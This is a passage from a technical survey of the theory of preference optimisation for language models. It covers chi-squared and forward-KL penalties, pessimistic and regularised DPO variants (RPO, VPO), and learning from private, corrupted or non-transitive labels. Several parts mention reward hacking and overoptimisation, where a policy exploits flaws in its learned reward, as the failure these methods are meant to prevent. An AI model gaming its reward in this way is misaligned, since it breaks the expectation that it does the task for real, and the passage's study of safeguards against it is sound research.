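An experiment with one small model on one task can show that the changed loss prevents a collapse that happens in practice. It can't establish that better coverage is the reason, because it didn't measure C^π or vary the coverage of the data. The KL divergence from π_ref was also lower under χPO at the same β, so a stronger penalty of another kind might also have prevented the collapse.

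There seems to be no independent replication of this test from 2025 or 2026. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) includes the chi-squared divergence among its baselines, but its experiments follow the original DPO set-up with shared hyperparameters and don't repeat the test with a weak penalty and long training. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to private and corrupted labels. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO outperforms DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but this isn't evidence for the chi-squared penalty because PEPO is a different method. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Laidlaw and colleagues as evidence that chi-squared penalties can prevent reward hacking, where a policy exploits flaws in its reward.

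### A fast rate with no coverage coefficient

The chi-squared penalty has an even stronger guarantee on its own penalised objective. The plug-in method reaches the 1/n rate without pessimism, and the bound contains no coverage coefficient.

The reason is easiest to see when the pure chi-squared optimum gives every response a positive probability. The formula for that optimum is linear in the reward, so an error e in the reward changes the policy by

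π̂(a) − π*(a) = π_ref(a) · (e(a) − average of e under π_ref)/β,

where π* is the optimum for the true reward. The objective is quadratic in π, so the shortfall is exactly β/2 times the sum of these changes squared, each divided by π_ref(a). This equals

(variance of e under π_ref)/(2β) = s²/(4β).

This formula, unlike the corresponding one for a KL penalty, needs errors to be small only under π_ref, the distribution the data come from. The bound s²/(4β) still holds as an upper bound when some responses have zero probability.

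Suppose the fitted reward for a response is 0.7 too high, and π_ref produces that response with probability 1 in 10,000. At β = 0.1, a chi-squared penalty lets the error add at most 7 to the ratio of the response's probability to its probability under π_ref, which raises the response's probability by at most 0.0007. Under a KL penalty, the same error multiplies the response's odds by e^7, or about 1,100.

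Zhao and colleagues prove this kind of bound for a whole family of penalties. Any penalty of this type can be written as β times the average of f(π/π_ref) under π_ref, for some convex function f. They require f to be strongly convex, which means that its second derivative is at least some α > 0 everywhere. The plug-in method then needs a number of data points of order

log N/(αβε),

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove a matching lower bound.

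For the chi-squared divergence, f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 and α = 1. The combined penalty in χPO is also strongly convex, because its second derivative, 1 + 1/z, is greater than 1. The KL penalty, f(z) = z log z, is not strongly convex, because its second derivative, 1/z, approaches zero as the ratio z grows, which happens when a policy concentrates on responses that are rare under the reference model.

Because many of these penalties don't give a simple formula for the optimal policy, Zhao and colleagues base the general proof on the best achievable value of the penalised objective as a function of the reward. The gradient of this function is the optimal policy, and the shortfall is the gap at r between the function and its tangent at r̂. Strong convexity of the penalty limits how quickly the function can curve away from its tangent. The limit for each response is proportional to π_ref(a)/(αβ),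 so the squared errors are again averaged under π_ref.

The simulations agree with the theory. With 100 responses and a linear reward, the curves for the three reference policies nearly coincided at large sample sizes under the chi-squared penalty but stayed apart under the KL penalty. On the handwritten digits, the difference between reference policies disappeared quickly as the amount of data grew.

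### How coverage returns on the plain objective

A learner can match the penalised optimum without knowing the rewards of rare responses, because that optimum barely uses them. The result therefore doesn't mean that a learner can find good responses without data on them. In the earlier example, where the best response has a reference probability of one in a million and the others earn nothing, the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 gives the best response 11 times in a million. A learner could reach this optimum exactly and still fall 0.99999 short on the plain objective.

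To compare with a policy π on the plain objective, we must add back that policy's penalty, β(C^π − 1)/2. For an exact optimiser with a pure chi-squared penalty, the plain shortfall is then at most

s²/(4β) + β(C^π − 1)/2.

The sum is smallest at β = s/√(2(C^π − 1)), where it equals √((C^π − 1)s²/2). This minimum again depends on the coverage coefficient and shrinks at the 1/√n rate. The bound has the same form as the guarantee of Huang and colleagues, with a smaller constant.

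The earlier example had 100 candidate rewards, R = 1, a 1% failure probability and 10,000 comparisons, which gave s² ≤ 0.048. For a comparison policy with C^π = 4, the bound is 0.27 at β ≈ 0.09. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 290,000 comparisons and a smaller β of about 0.017.

### Penalising the divergence in the other direction

Forward KL swaps the two policies in the divergence, so the penalty β KL(π_ref‖π) is β times the average of log(π_ref/π) under π_ref. It heavily penalizes a policy for dropping responses that π_ref gives, but barely penalizes it for raising the probability of a response that is rare under π_ref. For example, a policy that gives one very rare response half the time and otherwise samples from π_ref has a forward KL of about log 2 ≈ 0.69, however rare the response is.

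The optimal policy under this penalty is

π(a) = β π_ref(a)/(λ − r(a)),

where λ is above the largest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. If λ is only slightly above the best reward, the ratio for the best response can be enormous. The next table compares the three penalties on the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.1.

| Penalty | Probability of the best response under the optimal policy | Largest ratio C |
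|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.0011% | 11 |
| KL | 2.2% | 21,600 |
| Forward KL | 90% | about 900,000 |

Of these divergences, forward KL lets the optimal policy put the most probability on the best response, so it requires the most information about that response. If β > R, the ratio π/π_ref for the optimal policy is at most β/(β − R), but for smaller β no bound holds for every π_ref. The penalty stays finite even when π gives responses that π_ref never gives, so the analysis assumes that π_ref gives every response positive probability.

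*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pessimistic learner still achieves the 1/n rate on the forward-KL objective. The data in its theorems are noisy numerical rewards. For a table with S prompts and A responses, the learner needs on the order of C²SA/(βε) data points, where C is the largest ratio for the optimal policy. For general reward classes, the factor C²SA becomes C · D² · log N, with D² averaged over the optimal policy.

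Forward KL isn't strongly convex in the required sense, because its function f(z) = −log z has second derivative 1/z², which approaches zero at large ratios even faster than that of the KL penalty. The earlier pessimistic proof for the KL penalty doesn't carry over either. That proof relies on the average squared error falling along the path from the true reward to the pessimistic one. For forward KL, the corresponding rate of change depends on the skew of the errors around their mean, which can be positive or negative even when every error is an underestimate.

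Zhao and colleagues avoid the path altogether. Let g(a) ≥ 0 be the amount by which the pessimistic reward underrates a response, and let y(a) = 1 − π̂(a)/π*(a). The shortfall L has an exact formula,

L = β Σ π_ref(a) [−y(a) − log(1 − y(a))].

Because π̂ is optimal for the pessimistic reward, L is also at most Σ π*(a) g(a) y(a). Now define x(a) = 2π*(a)g(a)/(βπ_ref(a)), so that 2L ≤ β Σ π_ref(a) x(a) y(a). A standard inequality for convex functions says that

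xy ≤ [−y − log(1 − y)] + [x − log(1 + x)].

Summing the first bracket over responses gives L again. Subtracting it from both sides leaves

L ≤ β Σ π_ref(a) [x(a) − log(1 + x(a))] ≤ (β/2) Σ π_ref(a) x(a)².

The last step uses pessimism, because x − log(1 + x) ≤ x²/2 holds for x ≥ 0 but not for negative x. Substituting for x gives

L ≤ (2/β) Σ π_ref(a) (π*(a)/π_ref(a))² g(a)².

The C² factor comes from the squared ratio. In the one-in-a-million example, C² is about 8 × 10^11, so the fast rate has no practical use. With uniform coverage, the table bound depends on S, A, β and ε in the right way, since Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order SA/(βε). Their lower bound uses a uniform reference policy, which leaves open whether C² is necessary. As β shrinks, the same algorithm also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on β, at the slower 1/√n rate.

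## Pessimism through a worst-case reward and a supervised loss

χPO makes a DPO-style method pessimistic by changing the divergence. Another approach keeps the KL penalty and changes how the learner chooses the reward. It builds on FREEHAND, the algorithm that scores each policy by the least favourable reward still consistent with the comparisons. FREEHAND is hard to compute, but under some conditions a softer version of it reduces to DPO with an ordinary supervised loss added.

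### A game between a policy and a reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace FREEHAND's cut-off with a price. Let L(r′) be the average negative log-likelihood of the labels under a candidate reward r′, which is low when the candidate fits well. The learned policy maximises

the smallest value, over all candidates r′, of J_r′(π) − J_r′(μ) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + L(r′)/α.

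The objective is a game in which the policy maximizes its advantage over a baseline distribution μ, while an adversary chooses the reward r′ to minimize the sum of that advantage and a penalty L(r′)/α for poor fit. A larger α weakens the penalty, which makes the learner more pessimistic.

The learner never computes an uncertainty width, because the supervised loss limits how far the adversary can lower each reward. Suppose each response has its own reward, every comparison is between some response and the same baseline response, and the win rates are close to even. If a share q(a) of the comparisons involves response a, lowering its reward by e raises the average loss by about q(a)e²/8 and cuts the policy's advantage by π(a)e. With weight α on the advantage relative to the loss, the adversary does best with e = 4απ(a)/q(a). At α = 0.01, that is 0.08 for a response that the policy always gives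 and that appears in half of the comparisons, and 0.8 if it appears in only 5%.

The adversary's total charge against a policy is then about

2α Σ π(a)²/q(a),

until the range of possible rewards limits it. This has the form of a chi-squared penalty, but it depends on how often the data contain a response and not on how often π_ref gives it.

The game also works on the earlier four-response example of Huang and colleagues, where the data contain neither rare response. Both candidate rewards fit the data equally well, so the adversary picks the one that favours whichever rare response the policy gives less often. The policy therefore does best by giving the two rare responses equal probability. With n = 100, β = 0.1 and π_ref as the baseline, the resulting policy gives the safe response 97% of the time and each rare response 1% of the time. Its true reward is 0.497, compared with 0.20 for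 the plug-in policy.

### The guarantee for the game

The theorem of Liu and colleagues applies to the plain objective and assumes Bradley–Terry labels and rewards between 0 and R, with the true reward among the candidates. K is FREEHAND's coverage measure, the largest ratio of a candidate's error on the comparison policy to its typical error s on the data. K must be finite for the comparison policy but can be infinite for others. If μ = π_ref and π_ref generated the data, K² is at most C^π.

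The proof combines two facts. The learned policy π̂ has the best worst-case score, so the comparison policy π can't score higher. The true reward r is also one of the adversary's options, so the worst-case score of π̂ can't exceed its score under r. Together they give

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ max over r′ of { K·s − [L(r′) − L(r)]/α } + β KL(π‖π_ref),

where s is the error of r′. A candidate with a large error must fit worse than the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, L(r′) − L(r) is at least cs² − 3 log(N/δ)/n for every candidate, where c depends on the reward range. The harm from a candidate grows with s, but its price grows with s², so the harm minus the price can't exceed αK²/(4c). Therefore

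J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ αK²/(4c) + 3 log(N/δ)/(αn) + β KL(π‖π_ref).

If α and β are both proportional to 1/√n, the whole bound shrinks like 1/√n, and the learned policy's coverage doesn't appear in it. But the bound contains K², which can be as large as C^π, whereas FREEHAND's bound contains only √C^π. The dependence is worse because α is chosen without knowing the comparison policy's coverage, as β is in χPO.

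The constants are large. With 100 candidates, R = 1, a 1% failure probability, 10,000 comparisons and C^π = 4, the published bound is 1.3, which is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 6.7 million comparisons, compared with 1.1 million for FREEHAND. Some of this excess is avoidable, because the proof uses 1/(1 + e^R)² for the smallest slope of the logistic function, and the true value is e^R times larger.

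Liu and colleagues recommend using the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. The guarantee is tightest against the baseline, where K is zero. A response is at most twice as likely among the preferred responses as under π_ref, so their KL divergence from π_ref is at most log 2, and the bound in the same example falls to 0.26. The paper also extends the guarantee to a new prompt distribution. The bound against the optimal policy is then multiplied by the largest ratio of a prompt's new probability to its old one.

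### From the game to a supervised loss

Training a language model in this game would require finding a new worst-case reward every time the policy changed. Liu and colleagues avoid this by swapping the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary chooses the reward first and the policy is then optimized for that fixed reward.

The best response is the familiar closed form, and its value is β log Z, averaged over prompts. After multiplying through by α, the adversary's problem is to minimise

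α[β log Z − J_r′(μ)] + L(r′).

Write π_r′ for the penalised optimum under r′. Running the closed form backwards gives

β log Z − r′(a) = −β log(π_r′(a)/π_ref(a)),

so the bracket is the average of the right-hand side over baseline responses. L(r′) becomes the DPO loss, as in the original derivation. Since π_ref is fixed, its logarithm doesn't affect the minimum, and what remains is to find the policy that minimises

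DPO loss + αβ × (average of −log π(a) over baseline responses).

The second term is the supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains a model to imitate given responses. When the preferred responses are the baseline, this term adds no computation, because the DPO loss already uses their log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

The exchange requires the reward class to be compact, and to be convex or behave as if it were. In a convex class, the weighted average of any two rewards is also in the class. Linear rewards with weights in a ball qualify, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually takes a larger network.

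Under these conditions, the game has the same value whichever player moves first. The KL penalty ensures that the policies match too, because each reward has exactly one penalised optimum. Without the penalty, two responses might tie for the highest reward under the worst-case reward function. Any mixture of them would then be optimal for that function, including mixtures that do badly under other candidate reward functions.

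### How RPO performed

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, beta and gemma, with both DPO and RPO, keeping the other settings the same. They trained the beta model on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, and the gemma model on a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 judged the responses on two benchmarks. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a win rate against a GPT-4 model, adjusted here for response length.

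| Measure | RPO, beta | DPO, beta | RPO, gemma | DPO, gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the reference model | 79.0% | 77.3% | 71.7% | 67.3% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 23.3% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

RPO is slightly ahead in every row. In direct comparisons it beat DPO 56% of the time with the beta model and 54% with the gemma model. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points, and neither result alone rules out a tie.

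RPO also kept the log-probability of preferred responses notably higher during training, which Liu and colleagues interpret as less overoptimisation. This is weak evidence, because the supervised loss raises those log-probabilities directly, even if the policy still exploits errors in the reward.

### The same term with the opposite sign

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) derives nearly the same loss in a different way. VPO fits the reward by maximum likelihood but adds a term for J*(r′), the highest penalised objective that any policy could reach if r′ were the true reward. Offline, the term disfavours rewards with a high J*, which makes the method pessimistic. When people can judge new responses during training, VPO reverses the sign to favour such rewards, and this optimism encourages the policy to try responses that might be good.

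J*(r′) depends on the overall level of the reward, which comparisons don't determine. VPO therefore requires the reward to average zero under a chosen calibration policy, which plays the role of μ. The term then becomes a supervised loss on that policy's responses offline, while online it lowers the probability of those responses.

If the calibration policy is π_ref, the offline term equals a forward KL penalty up to a constant. That penalty alone barely discourages rare responses, so the pessimism has to come from choosing the reward and the policy together.

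The offline theorem of Cen and colleagues gives a 1/√n rate on the penalised objective for linear rewards. The theorem is weaker than a single-policy guarantee because its constants include the coverage of the learned policy. If that policy relies on a combination of features that the comparisons never tested, its coverage term can grow like √n. The bound contains the square of that term divided by √n, so in that case the bound does not shrink as n grows.

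Cen and colleagues tested offline VPO with three language models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired each question's correct answer with each of its incorrect ones. DPO's accuracy fell significantly after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's did not. This shows that VPO resists overtraining, but the task suits a supervised loss unusually well because the preferred answer is always correct. Imitating preferred answers would therefore help even without pessimism.

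### Sets of reward models and repeated games

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different weakness of DPO. Suppose each response appears in only one comparison and the policy can set every response's probability separately. Then, for any β above zero, the DPO loss keeps falling as the odds of each preferred response over the rejected one go to infinity. The loss barely constrains the rest of the distribution, so a policy can come arbitrarily close to the minimum while giving nearly all its probability to responses that never appear in the data and almost none to the preferred ones.

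Their remedy is to fit a separate reward model, then train the policy with a squared-error loss so that its implied reward gaps match the reward model's. If the reward model's gap is 1, then at β = 0.1 the target odds are e^10 times the reference odds, and pushing them further would increase the loss.

The pessimistic version uses a family of reward models and maximises the worst-case improvement across them. Fisch and colleagues show that this amounts to adding a KL term to the squared error. They report that the method performed similarly to earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data and better than DPO on biased data.

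*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024), by Xiang Ji and three co-authors, obtains a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes by playing the game over many rounds. As Huang and colleagues point out, the method has to solve a DPO-like problem about 1/ε² times, or 400 times for ε = 0.05, ignoring constants. It also makes the unusual assumption that every policy in the class is the penalised optimum for the reward when some other policy in the class serves as the reference. Moving from a policy to its reference always lowers the odds of a better response by the same factor, so repeating the move never leads back to the starting policy. A finite class therefore cannot satisfy the assumption unless all responses to each prompt are equally good.

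### Where the proof fails without convexity

Huang and colleagues object that the guarantee for DPO plus a supervised loss depends on convexity, which language models don't have. The guarantee for the game itself holds for any reward class that contains the true reward, convex or not, but exchanging the maximum and minimum requires convexity. Without convexity, the policy that minimises the combined loss need not have the best worst-case score, and the proof's first step fails.

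In the four-response example, the value of the game, measured as an advantage over π_ref after the penalty, depends on who moves first. It is 0.178 when the policy moves first, because the policy has to account for both candidate rewards. It rises to 0.267 when the adversary moves first, because the policy can then be tailored to the rare response that the chosen reward favours. The policy chosen for a single candidate is the plug-in policy for that candidate, which gives the bad response 60% of the time if that candidate is wrong.

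The supervised term can't identify the wrong candidate here. The optimal policies for the two candidate rewards differ only in which rare response they favour. π_ref produces the two rare responses equally often, so both policies have the same average log-probability on responses from π_ref. The averages are also equal when the baseline is the dataset's preferred responses, because neither rare response is among them. Both policies have the same DPO loss too, so their combined losses are equal for every α. Huang and colleagues conclude that, on their two-prompt construction, the combined loss has the same lower bounds as DPO alone for all values of α and β.

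A convex class would contain the average of the two rewards, which gives 0.5 to the safe response and to both rare ones. The policy for that average has a 0.89 higher average log-probability on π_ref's responses, so the supervised term would select it, and it also solves the original game. Adding this one reward to the class would therefore fix the example.

Huang and colleagues find it surprising that the optimistic version, with the sign reversed, has guarantees for online learning without convexity. One explanation is that the optimistic version maximises over both rewards and policies, and the order of two maximisations can always be swapped.

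### Whether the loss helps anyway

The counterexample has only two candidate rewards, so its reward class is far from convex. A large neural network may be able to closely approximate the average of two reward functions it can represent, in which case the exchange might be nearly valid. The papers don't estimate the size of the gap for a language model. The objection therefore shows that the theorem doesn't cover language models, but it doesn't show that the method fails on them.

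Adding the loss also has a good practical justification that doesn't depend on the game. In the setting of Fisch and colleagues, DPO has many degenerate solutions, and adding supervised loss on preferred responses with any positive weight leaves just one. For a single prompt with n separate pairs, that solution gives each preferred response a probability of 1/n. The policy then can't drift to responses outside the data, but supervised training on the preferred responses alone would produce the same policy.

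The gradients suggest that the supervised loss restrains the policy mostly late in training. DPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the wrong label. On the same scale, the supervised gradient has weight α. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.005, so the supervised weight on a preferred response exceeds DPO's only once the implied rewards give that pair's label a probability above 99.5%. Changing β rescales both weights without changing their ratio, whereas the supervised term can change the direction of the update.

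This is a plausible explanation of why RPO does slightly better than DPO, but it relies only on imitation, not pessimism. Liu and colleagues' benchmark comparison can't separate the effects of imitation and pessimism, because it includes no model trained only to imitate the preferred responses and doesn't vary how well the data cover good responses.

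## Private, corrupted and non-transitive preference data

Every guarantee so far assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and reach the learner unchanged. But judges may want to keep their true answers private, and someone may tamper with the labels. A group of judges can also collectively prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which no single reward function can describe.

### Randomising labels for privacy

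A label on a political or medical answer can reveal something about the person who gave it. Under local differential privacy, each judge randomises the label before handing it over, so the developer never sees the original. For any two possible labels y and y′ and any reported label z, the randomisation must satisfy

P(z given y) ≤ e^ε · P(z given y′).

Here ε is the privacy parameter, not the target accuracy of earlier sections. When ε is near 0, the report reveals almost nothing about the true label. The condition protects only the label, so the developer still sees the prompt and both responses.

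Randomised response, the standard mechanism for making preference labels private, keeps each label with probability σ(ε) = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise, where ε is the privacy parameter. At ε = 1 it flips 27% of labels, which is also how often a Bradley–Terry judge picks the worse of two responses whose rewards differ by 1.

If response a truly wins with probability p, its reported win rate is

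σ(ε)p + (1 − σ(ε))(1 − p) = 1/2 + (p − 1/2)/c, where c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The win rate's distance from 50% shrinks by a known factor c. A true win rate of 73% becomes 61% at ε = 1 and 51.2% at ε = 0.1.

The learner can undo the shrinkage by multiplying by c, but this also multiplies the sampling noise by c. For a fairly even pair, the average of n labels has a standard error of about 1/(2√n), so the error in p becomes c/(2√n), the same as we would get from n/c² labels without randomisation.

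| ε | Labels flipped | c | Effective share of the data, 1/c² | Labels needed to match 10,000 true ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 20 | 0.25% | 4.0 million |
| 0.5 | 38% | 4.1 | 6% | 167,000 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.2 | 21% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.3 | 58% | 17,000 |

For small ε, e^ε + 1 is close to 2, so 1/c² is about (e^ε − 1)²/4. Papers usually drop the 4 and multiply n by (e^ε − 1)². This shorthand is misleading for larger ε. At ε = 2 it multiplies n by about 41, which wrongly implies that privacy increases the effective sample size.

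The earlier maximum-likelihood argument needs only one change. The developer knows the flip rate, so the fit can use the probability that each candidate reward gives to the *reported* labels. The Hellinger bound holds for those probabilities as before. Two candidates' reported-label probabilities differ by only 1/c times as much as their true-label probabilities, so the bound on the reward error grows by c²:

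s² ≤ 2c² log(N/δ) / (σ′(R)² n).

In the running example of 100 candidates and 10,000 comparisons, the bound rises from 0.048 to 0.22 at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1 it is 19, above the largest possible squared error of 4.

Weng, He and Zhou (2026) prove in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that learners don't need a specially corrected loss for private labels, although some earlier work had suggested that they do and that maximum likelihood is suboptimal on such labels. They also use the same likelihood in χPO, which gives the usual 1/√n guarantee on the plain objective, multiplied by c.

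### Private labels under a KL penalty

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, combine the private fit with pointwise pessimism. The widths are c times larger than before, and the policy is the usual closed form for the lowered reward. Its shortfall on the penalised objective is at most of order

c² e^R D² log(N/δ) / (βn),

where D² is averaged over the optimal policy's responses. They also prove that, whatever the learner does with labels that satisfy the privacy condition, its worst-case shortfall is at least of order

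min{ C log N / (β(e^ε − 1)²n), √(C log N) / ((e^ε − 1)√n) }.

Here C bounds the largest ratio π_β/π_ref and can lie anywhere between 2 and about exp(R/(2β)).

The two bounds, which Wu and colleagues describe as matching, match in n, and in ε when ε is at most about 1. But the upper bound contains D² and e^R where the lower bound contains C, so the mismatch from the non-private problem remains. As ε grows, the private lower bound falls to zero, even though the number of true labels is still limited. For large ε, the non-private lower bound of Zhao and colleagues is therefore stronger.

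Privacy multiplies the penalised objective's 1/n bound by c² and the 1/√n bound by c, so in both cases the learner needs c² times as many labels to reach the same guarantee. Privacy also delays the start of the fast 1/n rate. With C log N = 100 and β = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the lower bound switches to the fast rate at 10,000 true labels, compared with 47,000 private labels at ε = 1 and 4 million at ε = 0.1.

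Wu and colleagues tested the method on a language model with about a billion parameters, using 38,821 comparisons from a public dataset on helpfulness.

| Method | ε | Effective number of labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 53.8% |
| Private pessimistic method | 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| Private pessimistic method | 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| Private pessimistic method | 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
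| DPO on true labels | – | 38,821 | 70.4% |

The third column is n/c², the equivalent number of true labels. The first private run had the equivalent of 97, so it unsurprisingly did no better than supervised fine-tuning. The gap between the last two rows is harder to interpret. At ε = 2, privacy reduces the equivalent number of labels by less than half, so much of the gap may come from the change of training method. The comparison doesn't include a run of the pessimistic method on true labels, which would have separated the two effects.

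### Corrupted labels

When labels are flipped at random at a known rate, the learner needs more data but can still correct for the flips. Tampering is worse because the learner doesn't know which way it biases the labels. Weng and colleagues use the Huber contamination model, in which each label independently comes from an unknown bad distribution with probability α.

Suppose α = 10% and a wins exactly half of its recorded comparisons with b. Its true win rate could be 55.6%, with every bad label favouring b, or 44.4%, with every bad label favouring a. The recorded labels have the same distribution in both cases, so they can't be told apart even with unlimited data. The reward gap is 0.22 in both cases but in opposite directions, so any policy loses at least 0.11 in one of them.

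When labels are both private and corrupted, the error depends on which happens first. If the labels are corrupted before they are randomised for privacy, the randomisation shrinks both the true signal and the corruption, and multiplying by c restores both. The lasting error in the win rate is then of order α. If the labels are corrupted after randomisation, only the signal has shrunk, so multiplying by c to restore it raises the error to order cα.

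Under strong privacy, corrupting the privatized reports can do much more damage than corrupting the original labels. At ε = 0.1, a response that always wins has a reported win rate of 52.5%, and one that always loses has 47.5%. Corrupting 5% of the reports can lower the first to 49.9% and raise the second to 50.1%, reversing even a unanimous preference. Changing 5% of the original labels instead can shift a win rate by at most 5 points.

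The guarantee for a comparison policy π on the plain objective is, up to constants,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ K · ( c√(log(N/δ)/n) + α ) if corruption comes first,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ K · ( c√(log(N/δ)/n) + cα ) if privacy comes first.

The factor K is e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C^π, where V is the largest reward gap that any policy in the class can imply, as for χPO. The algorithm is SquareχPO, an existing variant of χPO that replaces the log-likelihood with a squared error. It codes each reported label as +1 or −1, multiplies it by c, and fits the policy's implied win rate, on the same scale, to the result. Running it requires knowing ε, but not α or the order of events.

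An earlier analysis of the same algorithm had √α and √(cα) in place of α and cα. For 1% corruption before privacy, the new analysis lowers the term from √α = 0.1 to α = 0.01, before multiplying by K. This improvement is possible because the squared error is bounded, which limits the influence of any bad label. Weng and colleagues leave open whether maximum likelihood has a similar guarantee under corruption.

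A little corruption can still add a lot to the bound because of K. With R = V = 1, 1% corruption before privacy is applied adds 0.15 for a comparison policy with C^π = 4 and 0.74 for one with C^π = 100. The paper claims only that its bounds are tight up to K. If every response has its own reward, contamination shifts each win rate by at most α whether the response is rare or common, so multiplying α by √C^π seems to overstate the effect. When responses share features, though, small errors on common responses can add up to a large one on a rare response.

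The model also excludes an attacker who chooses which labels to change. If a response appears in 1% of comparisons, 1% contamination under this model corrupts about 1% of that response's labels. An attacker who chose the labels could control all of that response's labels with the same number of changes.

### Preferences that no reward can describe

Suppose judges fall into three equal groups. The first ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times out of three. No reward function can explain this, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If all pairs appear equally often in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts a 50% win rate for each pair.

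A general preference model drops the reward and lets the probability that a beats b be any number, as long as it and the probability that b beats a sum to 1. It is convenient to work with the margin

ℓ(a, b) = 2P(a beats b) − 1,

which runs from −1 to 1 and changes sign when the responses swap places. For policies, ℓ(π, π′) is the average margin when π and π′ each respond to the same prompt.

With no reward to maximise, theorists usually aim for the *minimax winner*, the policy whose worst margin against any opponent is highest. In the cycle, a policy that always gives A has a margin of −1/3 against C. Giving each response a third of the time yields a margin of 0 against every opponent, so that policy is the minimax winner. Because the comparison is symmetric, some policy always guarantees a margin of at least 0.

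The *duality gap* measures how far a policy is from being a winner. By the same symmetry, it is twice the best margin any opponent can achieve against the policy. It is 2/3 for the policy that always gives A and 0 for the even mixture.

### Why covering the winner is not enough

With a single reward, pessimism needs good coverage of only the comparison policy. Huang and colleagues prove that no similar guarantee holds for general preferences. They construct two problems that differ only in the true preference model, and the learner knows that one of the two models is correct. In both problems, the density ratio of a minimax winner to π_ref never exceeds 2. Yet for every sample size n and every algorithm, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the problems. A gap of 1/8 means some opponent beats the learned policy 53% of the time.

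For example, suppose there are three responses, and π_ref gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. Suppose also that A and B tie. In the first world, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B. In the second, A and B swap roles. The policy that always gives A is a winner in the first world, and the policy that always gives B is a winner in the second, each with a ratio of 2.

The data contain only comparisons between A and B, so they look the same in both worlds. A learner that picks A is right in the first world, but in the second it loses every comparison with C. Its best strategy is to give each response a third of the time. An opponent can still beat this mixture 58% of the time, which is a duality gap of 1/3.

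When a single reward exists, a policy that does as well as an optimal policy is itself optimal, so the data don't have to cover other responses. Here B ties with the winner A but always loses to C. To know that A is a winner, the learner has to know how other responses would fare against it.

The usual remedy is *unilateral coverage*, which requires the data to cover the winner paired with every possible reply. Cui and Du (2022) introduced the condition for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and showed that it is necessary in the worst case. In terms of ratios, the coefficient is the largest value of

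π(a)·π_W(b) / (π_ref(a)·π_ref(b)),

where π_W is the winner and π can be any policy in the class. If the class allows every policy, the first ratio alone can reach one over the probability of the rarest response, so this is all-policy coverage for one of the two sides.

### Iterative χPO

Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm with a weaker requirement, Iterative χPO. It first fits the margins ℓ by least squares, then improves a policy over many rounds of self-play, starting from π_ref. In each round, the reward of a response is its estimated margin against the current policy. The update raises that reward under the same combined penalty as χPO, plus a penalty for moving too far from the previous round's policy. The output is an even mixture of the policies from all rounds.

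Say that a reply is covered at level C if its chi-squared divergence from π_ref is at most C on every prompt. For a fixed confidence level, and with enough unlabelled response pairs for the self-play updates, the duality gap is at most of order

(advantage of the best reply over the best covered reply) + C · (log of the class sizes)/√n,

for whichever C makes the sum smallest. Both replies are to the learned policy, and the advantage is measured in margin.

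This is a local condition. The data may miss many strong replies, as long as some covered reply does nearly as well. If every reply is covered at level C, the first term vanishes and the number of comparisons needed grows like C² by the theorem, although the paper's discussion has C. In the example with replies A, B and C, the algorithm can't use reply C because π_ref never gives it. If the algorithm returns an even mixture of A and B, reply C has a margin of 1/4 and no covered reply has a margin above 0, so the first term stays at 1/4 however much data there is.

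### Pessimism in KL-penalised games

Ye and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem with a KL penalty. Each side pays for departing from π_ref, so the payoff to the first policy is

ℓ(π₁, π₂) − β KL(π₁‖π_ref) + β KL(π₂‖π_ref),

and the duality gap uses these penalised payoffs. The game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of policies that are each the best reply to the other.

*Beyond Pessimism* describes their algorithm as lowering the estimated margins until they are probably below the true ones, then solving the resulting game. As with a single reward, this removes the overestimate of the learned policy. The remaining error concerns how the equilibrium policy fares against the reply that looks most damaging under the lowered margins. The estimates determine that reply, so it could be almost any reply. Pessimism therefore still needs coverage of the replies, and the guarantee assumes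 unilateral coverage. The gap shrinks like 1/√n. Huang and colleagues add that the algorithm is computationally inefficient because it has to optimise against a confidence set of preference models.

### Reaching 1/n without pessimism

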